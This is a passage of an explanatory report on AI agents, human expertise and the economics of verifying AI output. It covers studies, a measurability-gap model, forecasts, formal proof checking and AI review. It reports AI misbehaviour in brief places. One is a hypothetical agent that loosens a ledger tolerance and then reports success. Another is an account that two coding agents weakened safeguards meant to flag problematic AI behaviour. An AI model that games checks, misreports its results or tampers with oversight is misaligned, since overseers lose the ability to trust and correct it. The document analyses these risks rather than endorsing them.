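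The outcome of a session can also affect the expertise rating. Claude judged both expertise and success from the transcript, so a user who struggled through a failed session may have looked less expert because of the failure. Tests link the two scores more directly, because asking Claude to run them can raise a user's expertise rating and passing them counts as evidence of verified success. A habit of asking for tests could therefore raise both scores without improving the software.

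This can't account for the whole pattern. Partial success requires no hard evidence, yet 23% of novice sessions fell short of it, compared with 8 or 9% of sessions at the intermediate level and above. Novices do seem to get worse results, but the study can't show how much of the difference comes from knowing less about the subject and how much from directing the agent badly. Controlling for the type and value of the task doesn't separate the two, because people doing the same task can still differ in both subject knowledge and skill at directing the agent.

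One way to avoid the problem is to measure people's knowledge before they use the AI. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, gave 100 university students in Zurich a computer science test, an essay to write and a general reasoning test. The students also used an AI agent to build or extend three small web applications without seeing the code. A grader scored each application without knowing who had made it.

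Computer science scores had a correlation of 0.39 with the quality of the applications, and essay scores 0.29. After the researchers controlled for general reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.28 and 0.19, and the one for essay scores was no longer statistically significant. Knowledge of computing seems to have helped even though the students couldn't read or edit any code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science may teach people to break problems down and specify how a program should behave.

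This supports the view that subject knowledge matters, but only up to a point. A correlation of 0.39 means that the computer science test predicted about 15% of the differences in results. The quality of the students' prompts was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.48. An expert graded the prompts without seeing the applications, but read every prompt in each attempt, and the later ones might have shown that the attempt was going badly. Students who used AI more often did worse (a correlation of −0.26), so frequent use isn't enough to build this skill. They also wrote weaker essays, which may partly explain their results.

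The Zurich result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that programmers had only a small advantage. However, job titles are a crude measure of what people know about computing, and the non-programmers who use Claude Code may know quite a lot. The Zurich students also worked from sample applications, so knowledge of a field such as accounting or law could hardly have helped them. Their test scores predicted skill at specifying software, which could count as knowledge of computing or as part of knowing how to direct an agent.

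Among professional programmers, knowledge of software and skill at directing AI tend to develop together. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which drew on 13 observations and 99 survey responses, found that experienced developers planned the work and supervised their agents closely. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, published by Cursor, reports that experienced developers wrote more plans before coding and seemed more proficient with agents. The difference in planning was small. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that developers with one standard deviation more work experience were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send planning messages first. They could have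 learned to plan from writing software or from years of handing work to colleagues.

An experiment at Texas A&M University suggests that skill with AI matters more than prior knowledge. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students spend three days learning about large language models. Some could use only ChatGPT, and others could use anything except AI. Students with ChatGPT improved more on average. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained most, but "AI Interaction Competence" did, which they define as the ability to prompt an AI system, check its answers and refine them.

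This evidence has its own circularity problem, because the students were using a language model to learn about language models, and those who already knew how to handle one had a head start on the subject. Students also rated their own competence in the survey, and confident students may differ from the rest in other ways. The outcome was an exam score, which measures what students learned but is weak evidence of whether they could direct an agent to produce reliable work.

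### Whether the two views conflict

Anthropic's study is compatible with Riedl and Weidmann's evidence that skill with AI is a separate ability. Anthropic found that expertise in the task mattered more than a background in programming, but it didn't measure skill with AI separately, so its study can't show that such skill is unimportant. Riedl and Weidmann found that solo ability predicted some of people's success with a chatbot, so subject knowledge could also matter.

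The two studies may emphasise different things because their tasks differed. Riedl and Weidmann's participants answered multiple-choice questions, so someone else had defined the problem and listed the possible answers. That removed much of the work in which subject knowledge would help most. Claude Code users had to decide for themselves what they wanted and when the work was finished.

The views do conflict over training. Lokshin argues that every hour of digital training takes time away from learning about a field, and would rather see stable careers and mentoring, through which people build knowledge over years. This argument is convincing against teaching people clever ways to phrase prompts, but weaker against teaching them to break up a job or test a script on last month's ledgers, because those habits don't become obsolete when a new model arrives. Lokshin would probably call these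 habits part of knowing accounting, but many good accountants have never had to test a program.

Anthropic could learn more from the data it already has by comparing each person's sessions on subjects they knew well with their sessions on subjects they didn't. There are far more sessions than people, so many users must appear more than once, and some will have worked on both kinds of subject. This comparison would hold each person's general skill with AI roughly constant, so if the same people did much worse outside their own field, subject knowledge would be the likely reason. Anthropic would have to measure that knowledge separately, perhaps with a short test or a record of professional qualifications, because using its present ratings would bring the circularity back.

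Other researchers could start with *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, from which Anthropic took many of its examples. They could rate only the opening message, before the agent's actions might influence the score. One rating would cover facts and rules that only someone who knew the subject would supply. Another would cover general habits such as defining when the work is done or asking for a test. They could then see which rating better predicted whether the work succeeded. The collection covers only early adopters who agreed to make their sessions public, so it probably contains few of the novices for whom knowledge seems to make the biggest difference.

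## The view that human checking becomes the scarce resource

Skill with AI and knowledge of the subject both help people check an agent's work. In a February 2026 model by Catalini and colleagues, agents produce far more work than people can check, so human checking limits how much an economy gains from AI. If the model is right, verifying AI output could count as expertise in the economic sense, because it would be valuable and scarce.

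### Two costs for every task

All the tasks in an economy can be ordered from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and each has two costs. The cost to automate, c_A, is the price of having an AI agent do the task. This price falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify, c_H, is the price of having a person check whether the result is right.

Catalini and colleagues calculate the cost of verification as the checker's wage, multiplied by the time until the true outcome is known, divided by the checker's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was worth backing. Someone is responsible for the investment until then, so in the model, verifying it is expensive even if reading the proposal takes an hour. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often foresee the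 outcome.

A firm automates a task when c_A is below w, the wage it would pay a person to do it. It can afford to verify the task when c_H is below B, the verification budget, which is the most it will pay to be sure of the result. Counting the tasks that meet each condition gives two shares:

m_A = ∫₀¹ 1[c_A(i) < w] di

m_H = ∫₀¹ 1[c_H(i) < B] di

Here i is a task's position in the line, from 0 to 1. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the integrals equal the share of tasks worth automating (m_A) and the share that people can afford to verify (m_H). The difference, m_A − m_H, is the measurability gap. The name comes from the claim that firms can automate any task whose results they can measure, however much education it used to require.

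The two conditions divide all work into four zones. The zone names are from the paper, and the everyday tasks are invented:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: translating a menu into a language the restaurant's owner reads | Runaway risk zone: translating it into a language nobody there reads |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: fixing a dripping tap | Pure tacit zone: settling a family quarrel |

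### Five tasks

Suppose an economy consists of five equally important tasks. The wage for each is $60 and the verification budget is $40.

| Task | Cost to verify | Cost to automate at first | Cost to automate later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching two ledgers | $10 | $20 | $5 |
| Counting stock in a warehouse | $15 | $200 | $50 |
| Estimating which customers won't pay | $70 | $100 | $25 |
| Forecasting sales five years ahead | $90 | $50 | $12.50 |
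| Choosing a company to buy | $300 | $400 | $100 |

At first, agents are cheaper than people at matching ledgers and forecasting sales, so m_A is two fifths. People can afford to verify the ledgers and the stock count, so m_H is also two fifths and the gap is zero. Firms are already automating forecasts that nobody can afford to check, but the stock count, which is easy to verify but expensive to automate, offsets the forecasts in the gap. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is a net figure and can be negative. The danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify, which make up one fifth of this economy.

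Suppose computing power quadruples, so automation costs fall to a quarter, and nothing else changes. Agents become cheaper than people at four of the five tasks, and the gap widens to two fifths. The stock count is pure gain, because agents now do it and people can still afford to check it. But the estimate of unpaid debts is now in the runaway risk zone, along with the sales forecast. If automation costs halve again, agents also choose which companies to buy, and the gap reaches three fifths.

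The example also shows how much the model simplifies by using one wage and one budget for every task. A firm about to spend millions on a company would pay $300 to verify the choice. Mistakes are often expensive in tasks that are expensive to check, so a model with a separate budget for each task would probably show a smaller gap.

### Who earns more, and who skips the check

Catalini and colleagues expect pay for measurable work to fall towards the cost of the computing power that could do it. Pay would rise for people who decide what agents should do, verify the results, and accept liability when those results are wrong. An accountant would earn little for producing a reconciliation and much more for taking responsibility for its accuracy. People could still earn a living where customers value human involvement for its own sake, as in live theatre.

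*Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026), a set of slides for a California state senator's town hall, depicts a firm's traditional staff pyramid turning into a sandwich, in which directors at the top set goals, AI agents in the middle do the work, and "liability underwriters" at the bottom verify and certify it. The full paper predicts that most managers who coordinate other people's work will lose that role, and that some firms may shrink to a single director with many agents.

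Many firms would also release work without verifying it because that would be more profitable. Suppose it costs $70 to check an estimate of unpaid debts, and one unchecked estimate in twenty is wrong enough to cause $3,000 of damage. The average damage is $150 per estimate, so a check that reliably catches the errors is worth paying for. But if the firm bears only a fifth of the damage, and lenders who trusted its accounts bear the rest, the firm will skip the check because it would save only $30.

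Strict liability or compulsory insurance would make the firm bear more of the damage and so raise its verification budget. In the five-task economy, after the first fall in automation costs, raising the budget from $40 to $100 would let the firm afford to verify both the debt estimate and the sales forecast, returning the gap to zero.

This prediction weakens the one about pay. Checking can be scarce for society while checkers still earn very little, if firms can profitably do without them. Catalini and colleagues expect expert checkers to find work mainly where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Pay for verifying AI output may therefore depend as much on liability law as on how hard the checking is.

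### How the supply of checkers could shrink

So far, the gap has widened only because automation got cheaper. Catalini and colleagues think it could also widen because people become less able to check.

They call one cause the missing junior loop. People learn to recognise bad work partly by doing routine work, which agents are taking over. In the simplest version of the model, experience grows with each hour of routine work or simulated practice, and a fixed share of it fades every year. It levels off at the yearly hours of practice divided by the share that fades. Suppose junior accountants get 1,000 hours of practice a year and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Their experience levels off at 10,000 hours. If agents take over 700 of those hours of practice, it levels off at 3,000 and each check becomes 3.3 times as expensive. Verifying the stock count would then cost $50 instead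 of $15, which is more than the $40 budget.

Simulated practice could replace the lost hours, and Catalini and colleagues think AI could make it better than much of today's training. An accountant, for example, might spend a month reconciling invented ledgers with errors planted in them. The simplest version of their model treats a simulated hour as equal to a real one, while a fuller version gives it less weight the less realistic the simulation is.

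The missing junior loop also depends on wages. The calculation above keeps them fixed, but in an extension of the model, experts' pay rises faster than their experience. An expert who checks twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour makes each check 50% more expensive. By that formula, losing experienced people would make checking cheaper, the opposite of the original result. Neither version accounts for the more obvious danger that an inexperienced checker will approve something wrong.

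The other cause is the codifier's curse, in which experts who correct an agent produce the data that later allows it to work without them. When the accountant adds the rule about invoices entered on 31 March to the agent's instructions, that knowledge becomes available to anyone who uses the file. Refusing to share it would achieve little, because another accountant probably knows the rule and will sell it. Experts might be better off if they all withheld what they know, but each of them gains by selling it first.

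Catalini and colleagues leave this process out of their core model to keep the mathematics manageable. Its effect on the gap is also unclear, because they say that records of experts' corrections make both automation and verification cheaper. The 31 March rule helps the agent avoid the error, but a less experienced accountant can also use the rule to know where to look for the error.

In both arguments, the scarce resource is experience in a particular field. The view is therefore closer to Lokshin's account of good checking than to Riedl and Weidmann's, although it includes the prediction that fewer and fewer top experts will hold the advantage.

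### Models in which AI makes human judgement more valuable

Earlier economic models were more optimistic about the human role. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats AI as a technology that improves prediction, and defines judgement as working out what the possible results of an action are worth. An AI might predict a 10% chance that a customer won't pay, but someone still has to decide whether losing the money would be worse than losing the customer.

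*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the same economists, shows that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers the return to others. It also shows that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would lead to a better decision.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues model someone who keeps improving a piece of work until they can't see anything else to improve. If the chance of spotting the next improvement is γ and each improvement is worth M after costs, the expected total is γM/(1 − γ). A person who spots the next improvement half the time can expect a total of M, and one who spots it 80% of the time, 4M. If an AI tool raises M from $10 to $20, the first person gains $10 and the second gains $40. The ability to see what could be better, which the paper calls opportunity judgement,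 is therefore always worth more with a better tool.

Payoff judgement, meaning knowledge of which action to take in a given situation, gains value only if the tool doesn't lead people to cut their own effort too far. The model also implies that AI may narrow inequality at first, by replacing skill in carrying out the work, and then widen it as differences in judgement matter more. Full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because it requires someone to specify the judgement in advance.

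Catalini and colleagues reply that agents are learning to exercise both kinds of judgement. They add that someone who can recognise good work from one agent may not have time to do so for a hundred. Their disagreement with Agrawal and colleagues is partly about how much work people can judge. A person's judgement may become more valuable for each piece of work it is applied to while covering a shrinking share of the total.

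Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, start from how firms divide work between people. Less knowledgeable people become "workers", who do routine tasks, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who help with the problems that workers can't handle. Who benefits from AI depends on how much it knows and whether it can work alone:

| Type of AI | What changes | Who benefits |
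|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as a worker | People move from routine work to solving problems | The most knowledgeable gain and the least knowledgeable lose |
| Works alone, knows as much as a solver | Some solvers move back to routine work | Both the most and the least knowledgeable gain |
| Can only advise | AI competes with solvers but not with workers | The least knowledgeable gain most |

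The economy produces more when AI can work alone, so rules that limit its autonomy would reduce inequality but also lower output. The results also suggest that demand for human problem-solvers could rise while AI agents are fairly basic, then fall once the agents become more capable.

In this model, whoever fails to solve a problem knows it and can ask for help. That describes an agent that reports forty unmatched ledger entries and leaves them to the accountant, but not one that widens the tolerance until only three entries are left and then reports success. Catalini and colleagues are worried about problems that, as in the second case, never reach a solver.

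### Whether checking stays tied to human time

AI can produce complex work at almost no cost, but the time a person needs to check it is "fixed by biology", according to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the model. This overstates what the model implies, because its formula allows checking to become cheaper when feedback arrives sooner, and the paper recommends tools for this purpose. An accountant who gets a list of the entries an AI agent treated differently from last month might finish checking in minutes instead of an afternoon. Some delays also have nothing to do with biology, since neither a person nor a machine can be certain that a customer will pay until the money arrives.

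*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a more formal reason to expect human checking to remain a constraint. It argues that any meaningful check must cover at least a fixed fraction of the output, so the effort of checking grows in proportion to the size of the job. A perfectly trustworthy agent would remove the need to check, but the experience needed to learn how far to trust an agent also grows with the size of the job.

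This view is too pessimistic for work in which a few errors are tolerable. If an accountant checks 300 entries at random and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the entries are wrong. The same 300 checks are enough for ten thousand entries or ten million. Sampling is much less useful when one bad entry could ruin the company, because a random sample will probably miss it. The need for human checking is therefore most likely to grow with output where single errors matter and nobody knows where to look for them.

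In the model, verification also depends on people partly by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution rather than verification once it can run automatically, as a software test does, so whatever remains will always need human time. The economic effect depends on how much remains, and this could shrink quickly, as it has in mathematics, where computers can now check many proofs.

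Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, considers what would happen if machine evaluation became cheap too. The paper was prompted by Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI designed for fast, structured decisions, such as whether a document meets a criterion. TypeSafe named it after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist associated with the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. Hill suggests that the same could happen with evaluation. A firm that now checks a tenth of its transactions might check all of them, or assess each proposal against twenty criteria instead of three.

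Even then, someone would have to choose the criteria, deal with exceptions, and decide whether the evidence was good enough to act on. Hill treats these as separate activities, so the cost of one can fall without the others becoming cheaper. An accountant might no longer examine individual ledger entries but still have to decide how large a discrepancy must be to matter and whether to approve the accounts. The scarce resource would then be people's capacity to set standards and take responsibility, rather than to check. This is a hypothesis, and Hill lists conditions under which it would fail, such as if the new checks were expensive to integrate or there were little demand for more of them.

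Catalini and colleagues include a penalty in their model for the blind spots that AI checkers share with the AI whose work they check. They assume this penalty is large but don't estimate it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures something related, the errors that AI judges share with one another. Nine AI models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine judges with that correlation provide only as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with roughly 94% if their errors had been independent.

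This supports the idea of a penalty but doesn't show how large it is when AI checks an agent's work. Kohli measured how often judges share errors with one another, not how often a checker shares them with the system that did the work. The sentences were also chosen to include many that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable minority opinions. Checking a ledger against bank records leaves less room for reasonable disagreement.

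### Which predictions have data behind them

The best evidence concerns automation. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for MIT Sloan, Murray notes that AI systems' accuracy on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in one year. But automated tests grade SWE-bench answers, so this progress came in work that is unusually easy to verify. Catalini and colleagues don't provide a comparable measure of how the cost of human checking has changed, so the widening gap remains a prediction.

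Some evidence supports the first step of the missing junior loop. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces work, while employment was stable or growing where it mostly assists people. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the next generation will be worse at checking. Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, which Catalini and colleagues also cite, bears more directly on learning. It found that trainees had to learn essential skills in unofficial ways. The codifier's curse has less support. Companies pay experts to correct AI systems, but that doesn't show that the experts' pay later falls as a result.

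The paper cites evidence that demand for freelance writing and coding has fallen, which supports the prediction that measurable work will lose value. It has no comparable evidence that people who verify AI output are earning more. The core model can't show this either, because it takes the wage and the verification budget as given. In a set of extensions, the authors discuss how pay would change, but they leave the full mathematics for a later version.

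The evidence that firms will knowingly release unverified work consists mainly of analogies. Catalini and colleagues point to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped drive buyers out of the US stock market within minutes, and to Zillow's losses in 2021 after its pricing software overvalued houses. Both cases show that automated systems can build up hidden risks, but neither involved an AI agent like today's or showed that a firm had weighed the cost of checking and decided against it.

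The sandwich-shaped firm is still mostly a forecast, but a market for liability has begun to appear. In February 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs launched an insured AI voice agent, after a certification process that used simulated attacks to estimate how often the agent would fail. This supports the prediction that firms will compete on their willingness to take responsibility for an agent's work, and suggests that they can do so by testing the agent in advance, without paying a person to check every conversation.

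## The view that AI will take over directing and checking

Catalini and colleagues expect people to keep checking the work after agents take over its execution. Patel's forecast implies that agents will also plan, divide up and check the work. The measurability gap would then close without more human checkers, and an accountant who learned to direct agents in 2026 might have only a few years to profit from the skill.

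Agents already plan their own coding work and sometimes review each other's. The *Call for Papers* for AISTATS 2027, a conference on AI and statistics, schedules an AI review, which authors receive with the other reviews. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer to make the one remaining decision, whether to deploy it.

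### What agents finish without help

In its November report, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the results:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
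| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success on the shorter tasks nearly tripled in seven months. If they kept growing at that rate, agents would complete about 71% of such tasks by May 2027 and 87% by December. Someone would still have to identify the one task in eight that failed.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the figures don't isolate improvement in the agents. Some of the rise could come from people getting better at choosing tasks, which would be evidence of human skill. The figures also leave out the researcher's work in deciding that a task was worth doing, even when the agent finished it "unaided".

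Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring is closer to checking work than to producing it, so checking won't necessarily be the last thing that agents learn to do. But monitoring is an easy kind of checking if someone has already decided which signs count as trouble.

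Longer jobs still depended on people. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in an earlier six-month period needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a small part of the agents' work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

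People outside the company are also giving agents bigger jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task worth more than eight hours of expert work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures don't measure how often the agents did what was asked. But nobody can closely watch three agents at once, so users who run that many must already rely on the agents to catch some of their own mistakes.

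Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that in OpenAI's data, researchers' use of agents had grown by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If agents were directing research as well as carrying it out, the number of experiments should rise along with their use. The bottleneck could be deciding what to test, but it could also be a shortage of computing power.

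### Forecasts a decade apart

Patel forecasts expert-level AI in every field by 2030, based on AI's success with well-defined problems whose answers are easy to verify. Patel thinks AI research consists largely of such problems, because a lab can test whether a change makes training more efficient without having a theory of why. AI could therefore soon match the best AI researchers. Automated research would then produce many years of progress in one, and the resulting systems would master everything else.

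The early steps have some support. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, estimated that Anthropic was improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that the estimate didn't come from a controlled experiment. The last step, which matters most to the accountant, has the least evidence. Faster research on problems whose solutions are quick to test might not produce a system that can determine when to write off a customer's debt.

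Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a slower transition. In a debate with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, ten years after Patel's date for expert-level AI.

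These dates refer to different events, so the disagreement may be smaller than ten years. AI could match the best accountants well before firms let it run their accounts. The difference still matters for anyone deciding what to learn. An accountant who is 25 in 2026 will be 29 in 2030 and 39 in 2040. Four years of using a skill could justify a short course, but hardly a new career. Even Erdil's date falls less than halfway through that accountant's working life.

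One reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that the forecast looked nothing like their experience. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel partly agrees, rejecting the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work and saying that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. This is why the accountant has to write the rule about 31 March into a file for the agent to read next time, whereas a human assistant would remember it. If a future agent learned from a single correction, much of that work would disappear.

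### What a proof checker does

Mathematics is the field in which AI has taken over the most checking, so it suggests what might be left for people. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof by Claude that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. OpenAI released its own AI-written proof less than four hours later.

The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means* (2026), Gil calculates a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450 for the numbers 1 to 9 in a three-by-three grid. Adding up all the products one by one soon becomes impractical, because a 20-by-20 grid has more than two quintillion of them. The determinant has a shortcut, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent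 has none that uses only addition and multiplication.

Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Claude proved the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), where n is the width of the grid and c is a positive constant. In an efficient method, the number of operations would be at most a fixed power of n, such as n³, which equals exp(3 log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, no efficient method exists.

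The paper is 70 pages long and, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, came with about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Lean has a small central program, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. For example, to prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, someone could define an even number as twice a whole number, write the two numbers as 2j and 2k, and show that their sum is 2(j + k). The kernel would check each of these steps.

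Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it and however convincing it looks. An AI system can therefore try thousands of faulty arguments and lose only computing time, because the kernel accepts only valid ones. When OpenAI described researchers' early work with GPT-5, it warned that the model could produce plausible but false proofs and that expert oversight was essential, but no expert has to read the steps of a proof that Lean has checked.

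Somebody does have to read the formal theorem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, calls this Lean's blind spot. The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem matches the one in the paper, or whether a definition has changed along the way.

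VP ≠ VNP has a trap of this kind. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A proof of the conjecture for every number system has to use a different formula in that case. A specialist would know to look for that formula in the formal statement, but someone who knew only Lean might not.

Checking the statement takes far less work than checking the proof, because the reader needs only the theorem and the definitions behind it. AI can help here too, for instance by comparing the statements in Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate formal versions. But the person who relies on the result still has to know what they meant to prove. In the ledger job, a formal proof could guarantee that the script never matches entries on amount alone, but the accountant would need to judge whether that rule was right for the company.

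Even in mathematics, checking remains slow without a formal version. OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, The Rundown AI reports. It also revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs came with formal versions, but the faulty argument presumably lacked a complete one, since a proof checker would have rejected the wrong sign.

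### Correct results that nobody understands

A proof can be correct and state exactly what its author intended without anyone understanding why it works. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, now treat this as a practical problem. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the reasons for studying it. Each author may submit at most five papers, but STOC's public list for 2027 still shows 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years.

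Every STOC submission now needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and why the result matters. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk and be visible in it. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The organisers therefore assess a proof's correctness and its authors' understanding separately. When people had to find their own proofs, a correct proof was strong evidence that its authors understood it. The video is a weaker test than it sounds, because reviewers don't have to watch it and can't ask questions, and an author could memorise an AI's explanation. STOC describes the rules as experiments, and it's too early to know whether they identify authors who understand their work.

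Outside mathematics, the value of understanding a result depends on why people want it. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, without that ability. Patel adds that mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas AI labs mainly want methods that work. Most employers are probably more like the labs. A finance director wants the accountant to understand a reconciliation because it helps the accountant catch errors and answer the auditor's questions. If AI agents did both reliably, few firms would pay for understanding for its own sake.

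### How long people helped chess computers

Patel's interview with the mathematician Terence Tao has a chapter titled "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer". Chess shows how such a partnership can end. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in a match in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the machines removed much of his advantage in calculation.

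In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. Their advantage was that they directed their three computers well, deciding which positions to examine more deeply and which program to believe when the programs disagreed. This is perhaps the clearest historical example of people skilled with a machine beating people who knew the subject better.

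That skill remained useful for years after the best chess programs could beat any unaided person. In a large open tournament in 2014, teams of people and computers still won more games than computers playing alone. By the late 2010s people could add little, especially after programs that taught themselves by playing millions of games overtook the older ones. The partnership lasted fifteen to twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, though its end is hard to date exactly.

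Human correction stopped helping because the programs' mistakes became too rare. Suppose a player spots half of a program's bad moves but also replaces 2% of its good moves with worse ones. If the program makes 100 bad moves in 1,000, the player fixes 50 and spoils 18, a clear gain. If a better program makes only 10, the same player, with the same skill, fixes 5 and spoils about 20, which does more harm than good.

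More generally, suppose a person catches a share c of the program's errors and spoils a share f of its good moves. If a spoiled move is as bad as a missed error, interfering helps only while the program's error rate is above f/(c + f). For the player in the example, this threshold is just under 4%.

People have more ways to be useful in office work than in chess. An accountant who suspects an entry can check the bank statement before changing it, so a false alarm usually takes a few minutes and does no damage. The accountant may also know something the AI doesn't, such as that a subsidiary enters invoices late, whereas a chess player and a program see the same board. And a company's goals can change, while the rules of chess fix what counts as winning. These differences suggest that people who direct AI will remain useful at higher levels of AI ability than they did in chess. They don't show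 how many years that will last, because AI may also improve faster than chess programs did.

### Whether AI can review AI

Most work has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, which checks mathematical proofs mechanically. An accountant can test a script against last month's ledgers, but no test can show that writing off a debt was wise. Where no test exists, an AI reviewer has to judge the work, and Catalini and colleagues warn that the reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that did it.

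AI reviewers are less effective when they share the misunderstandings of the agent they check. Suppose an agent gets 50 tasks in 1,000 wrong and an AI reviewer catches 80% of ordinary errors. If all the errors are ordinary, 10 remain. If half of them come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, it catches none of those and 20 of the other 25, so 30 remain. A second reviewer of the same kind reduces the total to 26, and adding more can't reduce it below 25. A person who noticed only two fifths of the shared errors would remove 10, while the extra AI reviewers could remove at most 5 between them.

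Nobody knows what share of agents' errors are of this kind, and Kohli's study of AI judges didn't measure it. People also share blind spots with AI, partly because it learned from their writing. Developers can also reduce the problem without adding people, for example by giving the reviewer bank records that the first agent never saw. The objection is strongest where the error is in the instructions. If the accountant forgot to mention timing differences, a reviewer that checks the script against those instructions will approve it.

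An AI reviewer is also of little use if the agents under review can tamper with it. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Someone has to control what the agents can change, as the accountant does by keeping the original ledgers out of reach, because better reviewing won't solve this by itself.

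### Goals and liability

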